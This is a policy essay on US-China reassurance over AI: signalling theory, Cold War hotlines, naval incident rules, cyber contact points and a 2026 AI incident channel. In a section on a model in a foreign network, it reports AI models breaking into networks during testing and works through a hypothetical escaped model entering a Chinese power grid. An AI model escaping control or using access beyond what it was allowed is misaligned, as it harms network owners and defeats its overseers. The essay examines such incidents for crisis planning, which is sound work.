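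Another option is to make exploitation impossible, for example by building only AI systems that refuse to help with it. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would also need to know that no other system was hidden in a secret data centre.

Even a sufficient penalty does not solve what Patell and Guest call the type-shift problem. Most signalling models assume that a state's type never changes, but elections replace leaders, and leaders may want more once they have more power. A signal that was honest under one president can therefore be worthless under the next. In their model, the rival refrains from war only if the chance of such a change is no greater than its loss from war divided by its loss from being exploited. For illustration, if the rival would lose 20 from war and 100 from being exploited, it will attack once it puts the chance above 20%.

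Regular talks help a little with this problem. Patell and Guest classify private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, but think that repeated contact gives a rival new evidence of whether intentions are changing. This modestly supports a standing dialogue like the one the United States and China agreed to in September 2026, even if neither side takes any single assurance at face value.

### Why doubt about superiority helps

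Reassurance looks almost hopeless if a rival is certain that the United States will gain superiority through AI and use it against that rival. Patell and Guest think real governments are much less sure. A rival may doubt that AI can give any state decisive superiority, that the United States is on course to get it, or that Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival.

The rival's estimate of its chance of being exploited is the product of three chances: that superiority is possible, that the United States will gain it if it is, and that the United States would then misuse it. With the same illustrative losses of 20 from war and 100 from being exploited, the rival attacks if this estimate is above 20%. If it is certain that the United States will gain superiority, Washington must convince it that the chance of misuse is no more than 20%. But if the rival thinks there is a 50%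 chance that superiority is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that the United States will get it, the chance of American superiority is only 25%. The rival will then hold off even if it thinks there is an 80% chance that the United States would misuse its superiority, so a fairly weak signal might be enough.

The rival may also expect to catch up, in which case the promise has to last only until it does, and the type-shift problem is smaller.

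This argument relies on doubts that may not last. Each large advance in AI could make superiority seem more plausible, so a signal that is strong enough this year may be too weak next year. Patell and Guest themselves expect governments to worry more about the threat as AI improves, even if it remains unclear whether superiority is technically possible. If they are right, states would do better to build up reassurance early, while it is still easy to do.

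### Divided governments, misread signals and third countries

All these models treat a state as a single player with settled intentions. But in the United States, a president may make a promise that Congress doesn't support or that the next president drops. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say over the use of force, which would make exploitation harder to carry out quietly, but several bills to reform war powers have failed. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner warned that AI developers' interests may also conflict with those of their home countries. Foreign governments may not distinguish between the two anyway. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

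The basic models also assume that the rival sees a signal and understands it. Small errors can matter a great deal. If observers get the earlier gesture wrong 10% of the time, either missing a real one or seeing one that never happened, a government that began at 0.50 and thinks it has seen the gesture should rise to 0.66 instead of 0.69, just short of the 2/3 it needs. An official who thinks that exploitative states would make the gesture as often as trustworthy ones should not change his mind. Macintosh makes the same point, without numbers, about notices of manoeuvres. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) analyses what happens over time. In its models, public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, but private ones can trap states in conflict, and limited memory can lead to repeated cycles of conflict.

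A signal can also suggest something its sender did not intend. Patell and Guest note that if the Pentagon announced stricter oversight of secret weapons derived from AI, other governments might conclude that such weapons were close. Yoder notes that a rival often can't tell which issue a gesture concerns. This is another problem for IFP's pairing of an AI dialogue with tighter export controls.

Most of the models have only two players, but a state has to give up more to reassure a rival when third countries are involved. If the United States gave up a military use of AI to reassure China, it would also lose that use against Russia. Allies can sometimes help by punishing a state that breaks its word, but Yoder observes that this works only if the state needs its allies and they could plausibly leave. Allies that share the state's rivalry may welcome the broken promise.

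A third country that keeps racing also makes mutual restraint less attractive to the other two. If this lowered the value of mutual restraint from 10 to 9 and left the other values in the first table unchanged, a trustworthy state would need to be 80% sure that its rival is trustworthy before holding back. The gesture that raised its belief to 69% would no longer be enough.

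## Emergency channels and rules for handling incidents

An emergency channel lets one government explain an event to another before the other acts on a guess. The United States and the Soviet Union opened the first in 1963. Navies and cybersecurity officials later made their own arrangements, and the US-China AI channel agreed in September 2026 serves the same purpose. Since the 1960s, these channels have had problems more often because the two sides have not agreed what to report, or because nobody with authority answers, than because of the equipment.

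### From the event to the follow-up

An incident has to pass through six steps, and any of them can fail.

1. Something happens that the other side might notice and misread, such as a collision between ships or an intrusion into a computer network.
2. An official decides that it is serious enough to report. Without agreed criteria, the official has to weigh certain embarrassment against a danger that may never arise, and will be tempted to wait.
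3. A known office, or point of contact, sends the message to its counterpart abroad. Someone must be on duty there who can reach the people who make decisions.
4. The receiving office authenticates the message, which means confirming that it really came from the other government. A closed line with agreed codes makes this easy. An ordinary phone call doesn't, especially now that software can imitate a minister's voice.
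5. The receiver replies, if only to confirm that the message arrived.
6. Both sides follow up with fuller findings, and may change their rules so that the same thing does not happen again.

A hotline provides only an office to call and a way to authenticate messages. Governments have to agree separately on what they will report and whether they are obliged to reply.

### The Moscow–Washington hotline

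During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposing a settlement. The Soviet ambassador later recalled that his embassy gave its coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. In June 1963 the two governments agreed on a direct line for emergencies, and it opened that August.

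The hotline between Washington and Moscow used teleprinters, although films show it as a red telephone. Written messages gave translators time to work, left a record, and kept the leaders from misjudging each other's tone of voice. Each side wrote in its own language. Operators sent test messages every hour so that they would soon notice if the line failed.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow was first put to serious use in June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote on the first morning, and he and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about twenty messages within a week. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. Soviet forces in the Mediterranean could have taken these planes for the start of an American intervention against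 Egypt. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin that the planes were only going to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Cairo. The message arrived in time to be useful, and the Soviet navy could check whether the planes did what Johnson had said.

The hotline left each leader free to decide when to write. In a second agreement, signed in September 1971, each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The side that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. This agreement is a closer model for AI accidents than the hotline, because it specified which incidents had to be reported, who had to report them and what else they had to do.

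In 1987 the two governments added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that can exchange messages at any hour. Most of the messages are routine notices required by arms control agreements. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) considers the centres as a model for AI. She sees value in their short, standard forms because agreeing on a form would make officials think through technical and organisational questions they might otherwise put off. But the centres pass on information that governments already have about their own weapons, and she argues that a similar centre for AI would be pointless unless states also regulated AI companies.

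### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet warships spent much of the 1960s following each other at close range. Crews aimed guns at each other and cut across each other's bows, and aircraft flew low over enemy decks. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships two days in a row in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks the next year, and in May 1972 the two navies' leaders signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow.

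It consists mostly of practical rules for captains and pilots:

- Ships watching a foreign vessel must keep far enough away to avoid the risk of collision.
- Ships must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's vessels, and must not shine searchlights on their bridges.
- Ships manoeuvring close together must use agreed signals to show what they are about to do.
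- Aircraft must approach the other side's ships and planes with great caution, and must not simulate attacks on ships.
- Each side must give mariners and pilots three to five days' notice, as a rule, of actions at sea that could endanger them.

Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances between ships. The Americans refused, and the agreement leaves the safe distance to the captain's judgement. It doesn't limit how many ships either side may have or where on the high seas they may sail.

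The agreement also covers what should happen after an incident. The two navies exchange information through naval attachés at their embassies, and delegations meet every year to review how the rules are working. At these meetings, admirals used charts and photographs to go through the cases one by one. Because the meetings were private, an officer could admit that one of his captains had behaved badly without publicly embarrassing his government.

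According to the American figures usually cited, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in 1982–83. These counts are rough because the navy doing the counting decides what is serious. It is better established that the navies kept meeting when little else in the relationship worked. The reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983. In 1985, after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany, a quarrel over the arrangements delayed the meeting, but the reviews then resumed.

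The agreement had no effect where the two governments disagreed about the law. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea. The Americans were asserting a right of passage, which Moscow denied, through waters it claimed as its own. Neither side had misunderstood the other, and the two governments settled the legal question in separate talks in 1989.

### American calls to Beijing

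The United States and China also have direct lines and written rules, but these have often failed when needed. Their presidents gained a direct telephone link in 1998. Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that when American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade the next year, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

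On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles from Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island without permission. A 1998 military maritime agreement provided for regular consultations but set no rules for emergencies. The American ambassador spent many hours trying to get a reply from officials in Beijing. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing.

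The US and Chinese defence ministries opened their own telephone link in 2008. In 2014 they agreed on rules for encounters at sea, which they extended to encounters in the air in 2015. In August 2022 China cancelled several sets of military talks in protest at US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart straight afterwards, but Beijing declined. China's defence ministry later said that, by using force, the United States had failed to create a proper atmosphere for talks.

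The US-Chinese rules of 2014 resemble the US-Soviet rules of 1972, so their content does not explain why the US-Soviet agreement worked better. Despite the 2014 rules, the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft by Chinese aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade.

A better explanation is that the American and Soviet navies both gained from safer encounters, because they shadowed each other all over the world and both had crews at risk. By contrast, American planes regularly patrol near China's coast, while Chinese planes seldom patrol near America's. Chinese officials have long objected to the patrols themselves, and rules that make them safer may also make it easier for the United States to continue them.

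The arrangements also differ in who runs them. A Soviet captain could answer a signal from an American ship under standing orders, but a call between defence ministers needs political approval, which Beijing can withhold to show displeasure. American officials think an emergency line should be used most when relations are worst, while China has treated military talks as part of the wider relationship and suspended them when it deteriorated. Cancelling an annual meeting between working officers is a weaker form of protest, though China has done that too.

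AI resembles both cases. American and Chinese companies both build powerful models, and both countries have networks that an escaped model could damage, so each country could benefit from warnings. But cabinet-level officials negotiated the AI channel as part of a wider bargain on trade, which makes it easier to suspend in a dispute over something else.

### Contact lists for cyber incidents

Cyber incidents resemble AI accidents more closely than naval incidents do. The victim often can't tell who is responsible, and the government of the country an attack appears to come from may know nothing about it.

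The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which grew out of the Helsinki process, has 57 participating states, including the United States, Russia and Ukraine. They adopted eleven voluntary cyber measures in 2013 and five more in 2016. Among other things, each state agreed to name a contact for cyber incidents, to consult others when there is a risk of misunderstanding, and to explain what its official terms mean. The 2016 measures cover protected communication lines, attacks on critical infrastructure and the reporting of software flaws. Nearly all the states have named contacts, and the OSCE's staff send test messages to see who answers.

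Governments rarely disclose when they use these contacts, so it is hard to know how often they help. The measures can't stop a deliberate attack. In February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe about an hour before Russian troops invaded. Ukraine did not need a consultation to clarify Russia's intent, because the invasion made it clear.

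Small groups of government experts at the United Nations wrote voluntary rules for cyberspace, and working groups open to all member states began discussing the subject in 2019. The experts' 2015 report recommended that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, and should respond to appropriate requests for help when critical infrastructure is under attack. A further report in 2021 recommended that a victim notify the state from which an attack seems to come. That state should acknowledge the notice, but doing so does not mean it accepts the accusation.

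These rules would matter if an AI model escaped from a private data centre. The host country's government might not know about the escape at first, but once it received a notice, it could no longer claim ignorance if it did nothing.

In May 2024 the UN opened a global directory in which states list diplomatic and technical contacts. More than 110 of the 193 member states had joined when the working group finished in July 2025. The plan calls for a test message every six months, and the UN secretariat ran a simulation exercise in 2025. In its final report the group agreed on a permanent UN mechanism to continue the talks from 2026. Even if the directory works in tests, a state can ignore a real request, and states with good reason to expect blame have little incentive to answer quickly.

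The best-known use of a cyber line was between the United States and Russia, which agreed in 2013 to use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for messages about cyber incidents. On 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, the Obama administration used this link to warn Moscow against interfering further. According to press reports at the time, the Russian answer was noncommittal. American officials saw no attack on the vote count, but emails that Russian hackers had stolen continued to appear. Nobody outside Moscow can tell whether the warning changed anything.

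The United States and China also agreed in 2015 to hold regular talks about cybercrime and to set up a hotline for disputes over requests for help. The talks lapsed after 2017.

### US-China talks on AI, 2024–2026

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them. American officials complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and Chinese officials about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. In November 2024, however, the two presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

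The subject came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman as saying that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments. Neither side set one up at the time. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the Trump administration's first AI talks with China would take place before Xi's visit to Washington. Some former American officials supported the plan, arguing in Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that safety talks offer Washington a view of China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could read the same argument, which gives them a reason to disclose less in the talks.

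In mid-September, a group of American and Chinese security experts published proposals for AI emergencies. They worried that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the threatened government might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had ordered it (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*). The experts wanted to put nuclear systems off limits and keep humans in control of serious cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. They also proposed a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI.

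On 20 September, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. He wanted more openness "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The two sides kept chip export controls out of the proposal, and China had not accepted it by the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive, and as part of trade consultations.

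US-China relations were cool. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their output. China called the accusation groundless. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told them that the alert system did not need strategic trust, only an acknowledgement that both countries were vulnerable. He thought it could become the first US-China mechanism designed for AI crises.

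Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit, the two governments announced that they had agreed to set up the channel.

### The American and Chinese texts

Neither announcement contains more than a few sentences about AI. The table compares the Chinese text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) with the White House wording quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

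| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Emergency channel | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

The difference in names could lead the two countries to disagree about which incidents to report. The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text doesn't use it. Trump uses it for AI in general, so the two texts may well mean the same thing. But most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An American official who wanted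 to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary chatbot could argue that it was not an "SI incident", while a Chinese official working from the other text would expect a report.

The Chinese text lists the AI channel separately from the two militaries' planned memorandum on crisis communication. Neither announcement explains which channel the two governments should use if an AI system enters a military network.

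Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and let the two countries compare how they test advanced models before release. He also described a direct way for either government to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. This suggests that a model's country of origin has to report first, as in the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. It is unclear whether a government that finds an unknown AI system in its networks can use the channel to ask about it.

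EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that a week later, public statements still had not specified who would staff the channel, which incidents the two sides had to report, what either should do after an alert, or whether they had to reply. China's public summary also left out the work on testing that Bessent expected. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

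Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese account doesn't mention the incident channel, but it is too short to be a full record. It does mention an "action plan" for the overall relationship, which officials could use to work out the channel's details. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the summit he opposed global rules that could constrain AI. An alert channel between two governments is compatible with that position. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi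 signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that a channel was well within reach, but that the two governments might not use it effectively and that it did not include private companies. The record of US-China military lines supports his doubt about use, and the events of summer 2026 support his point about companies.

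### A model in a foreign network

AI systems have already entered networks without authorization. OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and one of the company's models also got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. EconoTimes reports that this happened in June during an internal training and testing exercise, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally and the data were mostly statistics, but a similar accident involving China could be much more dangerous.

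Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills in a closed environment. The model escapes, picks up a stolen password and enters the network of a company that runs a Chinese province's power grid. It is three in the morning in China and late morning in California. Chinese engineers notice an intruder that works very fast, tries several methods at once and sends its traffic through an American data centre. To them, this looks like preparation for an attack on the grid.

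| Matter | What Washington needs to know | What Beijing needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is over | Whether the company has stopped every copy of the model | Whether the intruder is still in the network |
| Who was responsible | Whether the model escaped, an employee directed it or a thief was running a stolen copy | Whether the US government ordered the intrusion |
| Possible harm | What task the model had, and what it tried to do | Whether it changed anything that could cut off power |
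| Spread | Which other networks the model reached | Whether it reached any military systems |
| Authority | Who may pass the company's data to China | Who can delay retaliation while engineers investigate |

The US government may know none of this in the first hour. The company's engineers may not have noticed the escape, or they may still be trying to shut the model down and not yet have called a lawyer or the government. Al-Sayed points out that some of the 2026 breaches came to light only months later, and some only because companies reported them. A hotline between governments would not have shortened those delays. To shorten them, the US government would need to require companies to report an escape within hours, and it would need someone on duty who understood the report.

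If Beijing asks about an incident first, Washington may honestly have to answer "we don't know yet", which could easily sound evasive. It would help if the two governments had agreed in advance that either can confirm receipt of a question without accepting blame, as the UN experts recommended for cyber incidents, and that it will send an update within a fixed time even if it has learned nothing new.

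If Washington finds out first, a useful first alert would be short. It would name the affected network, give the time the model entered, state that the government did not order the intrusion, describe what the company has done to stop the model, list what is still unknown, and promise an update in two hours.

Chinese officials could misread even this message as part of an attack. If the province lost power while they were reading it, they might conclude that Washington was trying to delay their response. They might also take the message as a veiled threat, since it shows that an American system can get into the grid. The danger would be greater if the intruder had reached systems connected with nuclear forces. Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with very serious effects, so a misunderstanding over a cyber intrusion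 could escalate beyond cyberspace.

A state told that an escaped model caused an intrusion could also read the explanation as an excuse, since a government caught spying would find it convenient to blame a model and the claim would be hard to disprove from outside. Suppose Beijing starts with a 40% suspicion that the intrusion was deliberate. It thinks Washington would send a simple denial 70% of the time after an accident and 35% of the time after a deliberate intrusion. The denial should then lower Beijing's suspicion only to (0.4 × 0.35) / (0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.7), or 25%.

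The message would be more convincing if it helped the Chinese engineers remove the intruder. Washington could send the stolen password, the addresses of the machines the model used and a record of the commands it gave. A spy agency that wanted to keep its access would be very reluctant to do this, so sending the details would be evidence of an accident. As an illustration, if Beijing thought it would receive such details 60% of the time after an accident but only 5% of the time after a deliberate intrusion, its estimate of the chance that the intrusion was deliberate should fall from 40% to about 5%. The contents of an alert therefore matter as much as its speed. The details would also have to be ready to send, but American lawyers might want days to decide whether the company could share them, and the company might fear revealing how its model works.

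The Chinese side would also have reason to hold back, because to confirm what the model had done, it might have to reveal which parts of the grid were badly protected. It could still reply that it had received the alert, was checking the details and would report any sign that the model was still active. Washington would need to know at least whether the model was still active, because a copy left running in the Chinese network could go on to attack somewhere else.

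Over the following weeks, engineers from the two countries would compare records, and officials would have to decide whether an accident like this should lead to compensation or a change in how companies test hacking skills. The American and Soviet navies held an annual meeting where officers could review each incident in private. The September texts provide for a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits but don't mention regular incident reviews or drills. A practice alert about an imaginary escape would show whether someone in the Beijing office answers at three in the morning and whether the Washington office can reach the right person at an AI company.

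## Advance notice of military exercises, missile launches and training runs

When a government plans something that could alarm a rival, such as a large military exercise or a missile test, it can announce the plan beforehand. European states have had rules for announcing exercises since 1975, and Washington and Moscow have warned each other of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. No rival states have yet agreed to announce AI training runs.

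### The parts of a notification rule

Anyone drafting an advance-notice rule has to decide which activities it covers, what threshold triggers notice, how early the notice must arrive, what it must contain and who may check it.

A loose answer to any of these questions lets a reluctant government avoid scrutiny. The rules agreed in Stockholm in 1986 covered troops exercising "under a single operational command", so a general could try to avoid them by putting half his force under a second commander. He could also announce 12,700 troops to stay below a threshold of 13,000. A short notice period leaves no time to send observers, who also need map references to know where to go.

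### From Helsinki to Vienna

The European rules became stricter in steps between 1975 and 1992.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 1990 | Vienna, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States must announce | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Notice period | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| States must invite observers | Never; the host decides | From 17,000 troops | From 17,000 troops | From 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
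| Inspections a state must accept | None | Three a year | Three a year | Three a year |

The Helsinki rules covered only Soviet territory within 250 kilometres of the country's European borders, while the Stockholm rules reached the Ural Mountains. For the first eighteen months in Stockholm, the Soviet Union and its allies argued for declarations of good intent and NATO argued for concrete rules, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*. Agreement became possible in late summer 1986, when Moscow showed it would accept inspections on Soviet soil. The negotiators then spent three days arguing mainly about the threshold, and NATO settled for a higher figure than it wanted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*. They stopped the conference clock on 19 September, their deadline,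 and finished on the 22nd.

Under the Stockholm text, a notice had to give the purpose of the exercise, the dates and area of each phase, the level of command, and the numbers of troops, tanks, heavy guns and helicopters. Every November, states also exchanged a calendar of the coming year's exercises. They could not hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops unless it was in that calendar, or one of more than 75,000 unless they had also announced it a year before that calendar. A government that suddenly assembled an army group would therefore be breaking a rule, even if it said the troops were there for training.

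A state that doubted a rival's notice or suspected an unannounced exercise could ask to inspect the area. The host had to reply within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors had 48 hours to survey the area from the ground or the air, using their own cameras and binoculars. The host could keep them out of sensitive sites, but could refuse an inspection only if it had already accepted three that year or one from the same country.

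The text also made an exception, which mattered a great deal later, for exercises that commanders ordered without warning the troops in order to test their readiness. The state had to announce such an exercise only when it began, and had to invite observers only if it lasted more than 72 hours.

The Vienna Document of 1990 kept these rules and added a yearly exchange of data on forces and weapons. The latest edition, from 2011, keeps the 1992 thresholds for troops and tanks, and the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) lists others for armoured vehicles and artillery. But armies shrank after the Cold War, and by 2010 most exercises were below the thresholds. According to a 2010 OSCE article, the deployments before the war between Russia and Georgia in August 2008 did not require observers. The article also describes a rush of inspections at the start of each year, after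 which a state that had accepted three could refuse any more until January.

### Exercises just under the threshold

In September 2017 Russia and Belarus held an exercise called Zapad ("West"). Russia's defence ministry announced 12,700 troops, 300 short of the number that required observers. NATO (2017) put the real figure at 60,000 to 70,000, and The Strategist's *Zapad 2017* put it at about 48,000. Dmitry Gorenburg, a specialist on the Russian military, thought the official count was probably fairly accurate for Belarus and nearby parts of Russia, but that other exercises seemed to be running alongside it (quoted in Business Insider's *Russia just finished the Zapad military exercises that freaked out NATO*).

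These estimates differ largely because the analysts disagree about what counted as one exercise. RUSI's *Zapad-2017* says that denying that several exercises belong to one plan is a standard Russian trick.

NATO is a party to this dispute, but the troop numbers Russia itself announced follow a suspicious pattern. In NATO's list of Russia's main yearly exercises from 2008 to 2017, the six in the west and south all had official totals of 8,000 to 12,700 troops. In the centre and east, which NATO describes as outside the area the Vienna Document covers, Russia announced 100,000 troops in 2014 and 95,000 in 2015. Western armies have also held exercises above the threshold, but War on the Rocks notes that they let observers watch one in 2017 with about 25,000 troops.

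Russia also made heavy use of the exception for surprise exercises. President Putin ordered higher readiness in 2013, and by November 2017 Russia had held 24 very large surprise exercises, according to its chief of general staff. Some reportedly involved about 150,000 troops. NATO accuses Russia of using one to hide troop movements at the start of the Ukraine crisis in 2014. The exception was sensible, because no army can test its readiness with six weeks' warning, but it also covered the kind of sudden mobilisation that neighbours feared most.

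### The breakdown of the Vienna Document

Ukraine used the Vienna Document in 2021 to ask Russia why it was massing forces near the border. Russia replied that it had no obligation to explain, though it let Swiss inspectors visit areas near Voronezh and Belgorod (Hernández 2023, *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange*). In January 2022 Latvia asked to inspect a joint exercise that Russia was preparing with Belarus. Russia refused because of Covid-19 and then stopped accepting inspections altogether, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The next month Russia's ambassador in Minsk said the forces in Belarus were too few to require notice, and two weeks later some of those forces invaded Ukraine.

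The refusals were a warning, because a government with nothing to hide could easily have shown it. But Western governments already had satellite images of the build-up, and neither the refusals nor the images stopped the invasion.

On 16 January 2023 Russia announced that it would not send its yearly data on its armed forces. The head of its delegation said that the Czech Republic had stopped applying the document to Russia, that Ukraine was refusing to take part, and that both would receive any data Russia sent. The defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, had already argued that without trust the verification mechanism "actually becomes a source of intelligence information". According to Hernández, 54 of the 57 member states had sent their data by the next month, so the exchange continued among most states but not among those that most needed it.

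Each side had also turned down the other's attempts to update the rules. Russia proposed changes several times before 2014, but NATO members showed little interest, mainly because Russia had suspended a treaty limiting tanks and other heavy weapons in Europe. Russia has blocked every update since 2016, including a package that Germany and 33 other states proposed in 2019, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025). In December 2026 the new head of Russia's delegation questioned whether the OSCE should have any part in future arms control, according to Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026).

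### Missile launches

Advance notice is more urgent for a missile test than for an exercise because a radar crew may have only minutes to decide whether a launch is an attack. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce launches that would cross their own borders toward the other country. In May 1988 they extended this to every launch of a land-based intercontinental missile or a submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice must arrive through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers at least 24 hours ahead and give the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warhead should land. The notice stays valid for four days, so a short weather delay doesn't require a second one.

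This agreement has outlasted much of the arms control between the two countries. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, but said it would keep announcing launches under the 1988 agreement.

Unlike the Vienna Document, the 1988 agreement has no size threshold that a state could stay under to avoid giving notice. Neither side could hide an unannounced launch, because American and Russian satellites can detect a missile's hot exhaust within minutes. A state that announces a launch also benefits more than one that announces an exercise, because a rival might otherwise mistake its missile for an attack.

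A notice still has to reach the people monitoring for launches. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but nobody told the radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile fired from a submarine. Officers brought President Yeltsin the briefcase from which he could have ordered a nuclear strike, and he waited until it was clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

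The Hague Code of Conduct extended launch notices to many more countries. It opened in November 2002 with 93 states, and more than 140 now belong, including the United States, Russia and India. Members promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, giving the general type, launch area, direction and window of time. They also promise to publish a yearly outline of their missile policies. The Code is voluntary, sets no minimum notice period and has no inspectors.

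Compliance has been uneven. The United States sent no launch notices in the Code's early years, and Russia suspended its own in 2008 in protest. In 2010 the United States said it would begin announcing most of its long-range missile tests as well as civilian space launches. China, Pakistan, Iran, Israel and North Korea have never joined, although China has exchanged launch notices with Russia under a separate agreement since 2009. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give each other three days' notice of ballistic missile tests, but the agreement did not cover cruise missiles like the one India fired into Pakistan by mistake in March 2022.

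On 25 September 2024 China fired an intercontinental missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific, its first such test over that ocean since 1980. China told the United States beforehand, although the two had no launch notification agreement, and the Pentagon welcomed this as a step in the right direction. Japan said China had not told it about the missile, and Kiribati, a Pacific island state, complained that it had received no notice either. When notice is voluntary, a government can choose whom to tell. The test still alarmed several countries, which objected to the missile itself as well as the surprise.

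### Space

Experts from 15 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on transparency measures for outer space in a 2013 report to the United Nations. They recommended that states announce launches, manoeuvres that could bring a satellite dangerously close to another country's, risky re-entries into the atmosphere, and any deliberate destruction of an object in orbit.

The recommendations were voluntary. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its old satellites with a missile without specific warning. The explosion produced more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, took shelter in their spacecraft. Russian experts had helped write the recommendation eight years earlier, but Russia's armed forces had reason not to follow it, because with notice the United States would have known when to watch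 a weapons test.

### A notice for training runs

The Hague Code covers both rockets that carry satellites and rockets that carry warheads. The two can closely resemble each other, and because the Code covers both, members need not agree on which is which. A rule for AI could avoid a similar difficulty by covering every large training run, whether the developer was making a chatbot or a military planning system.

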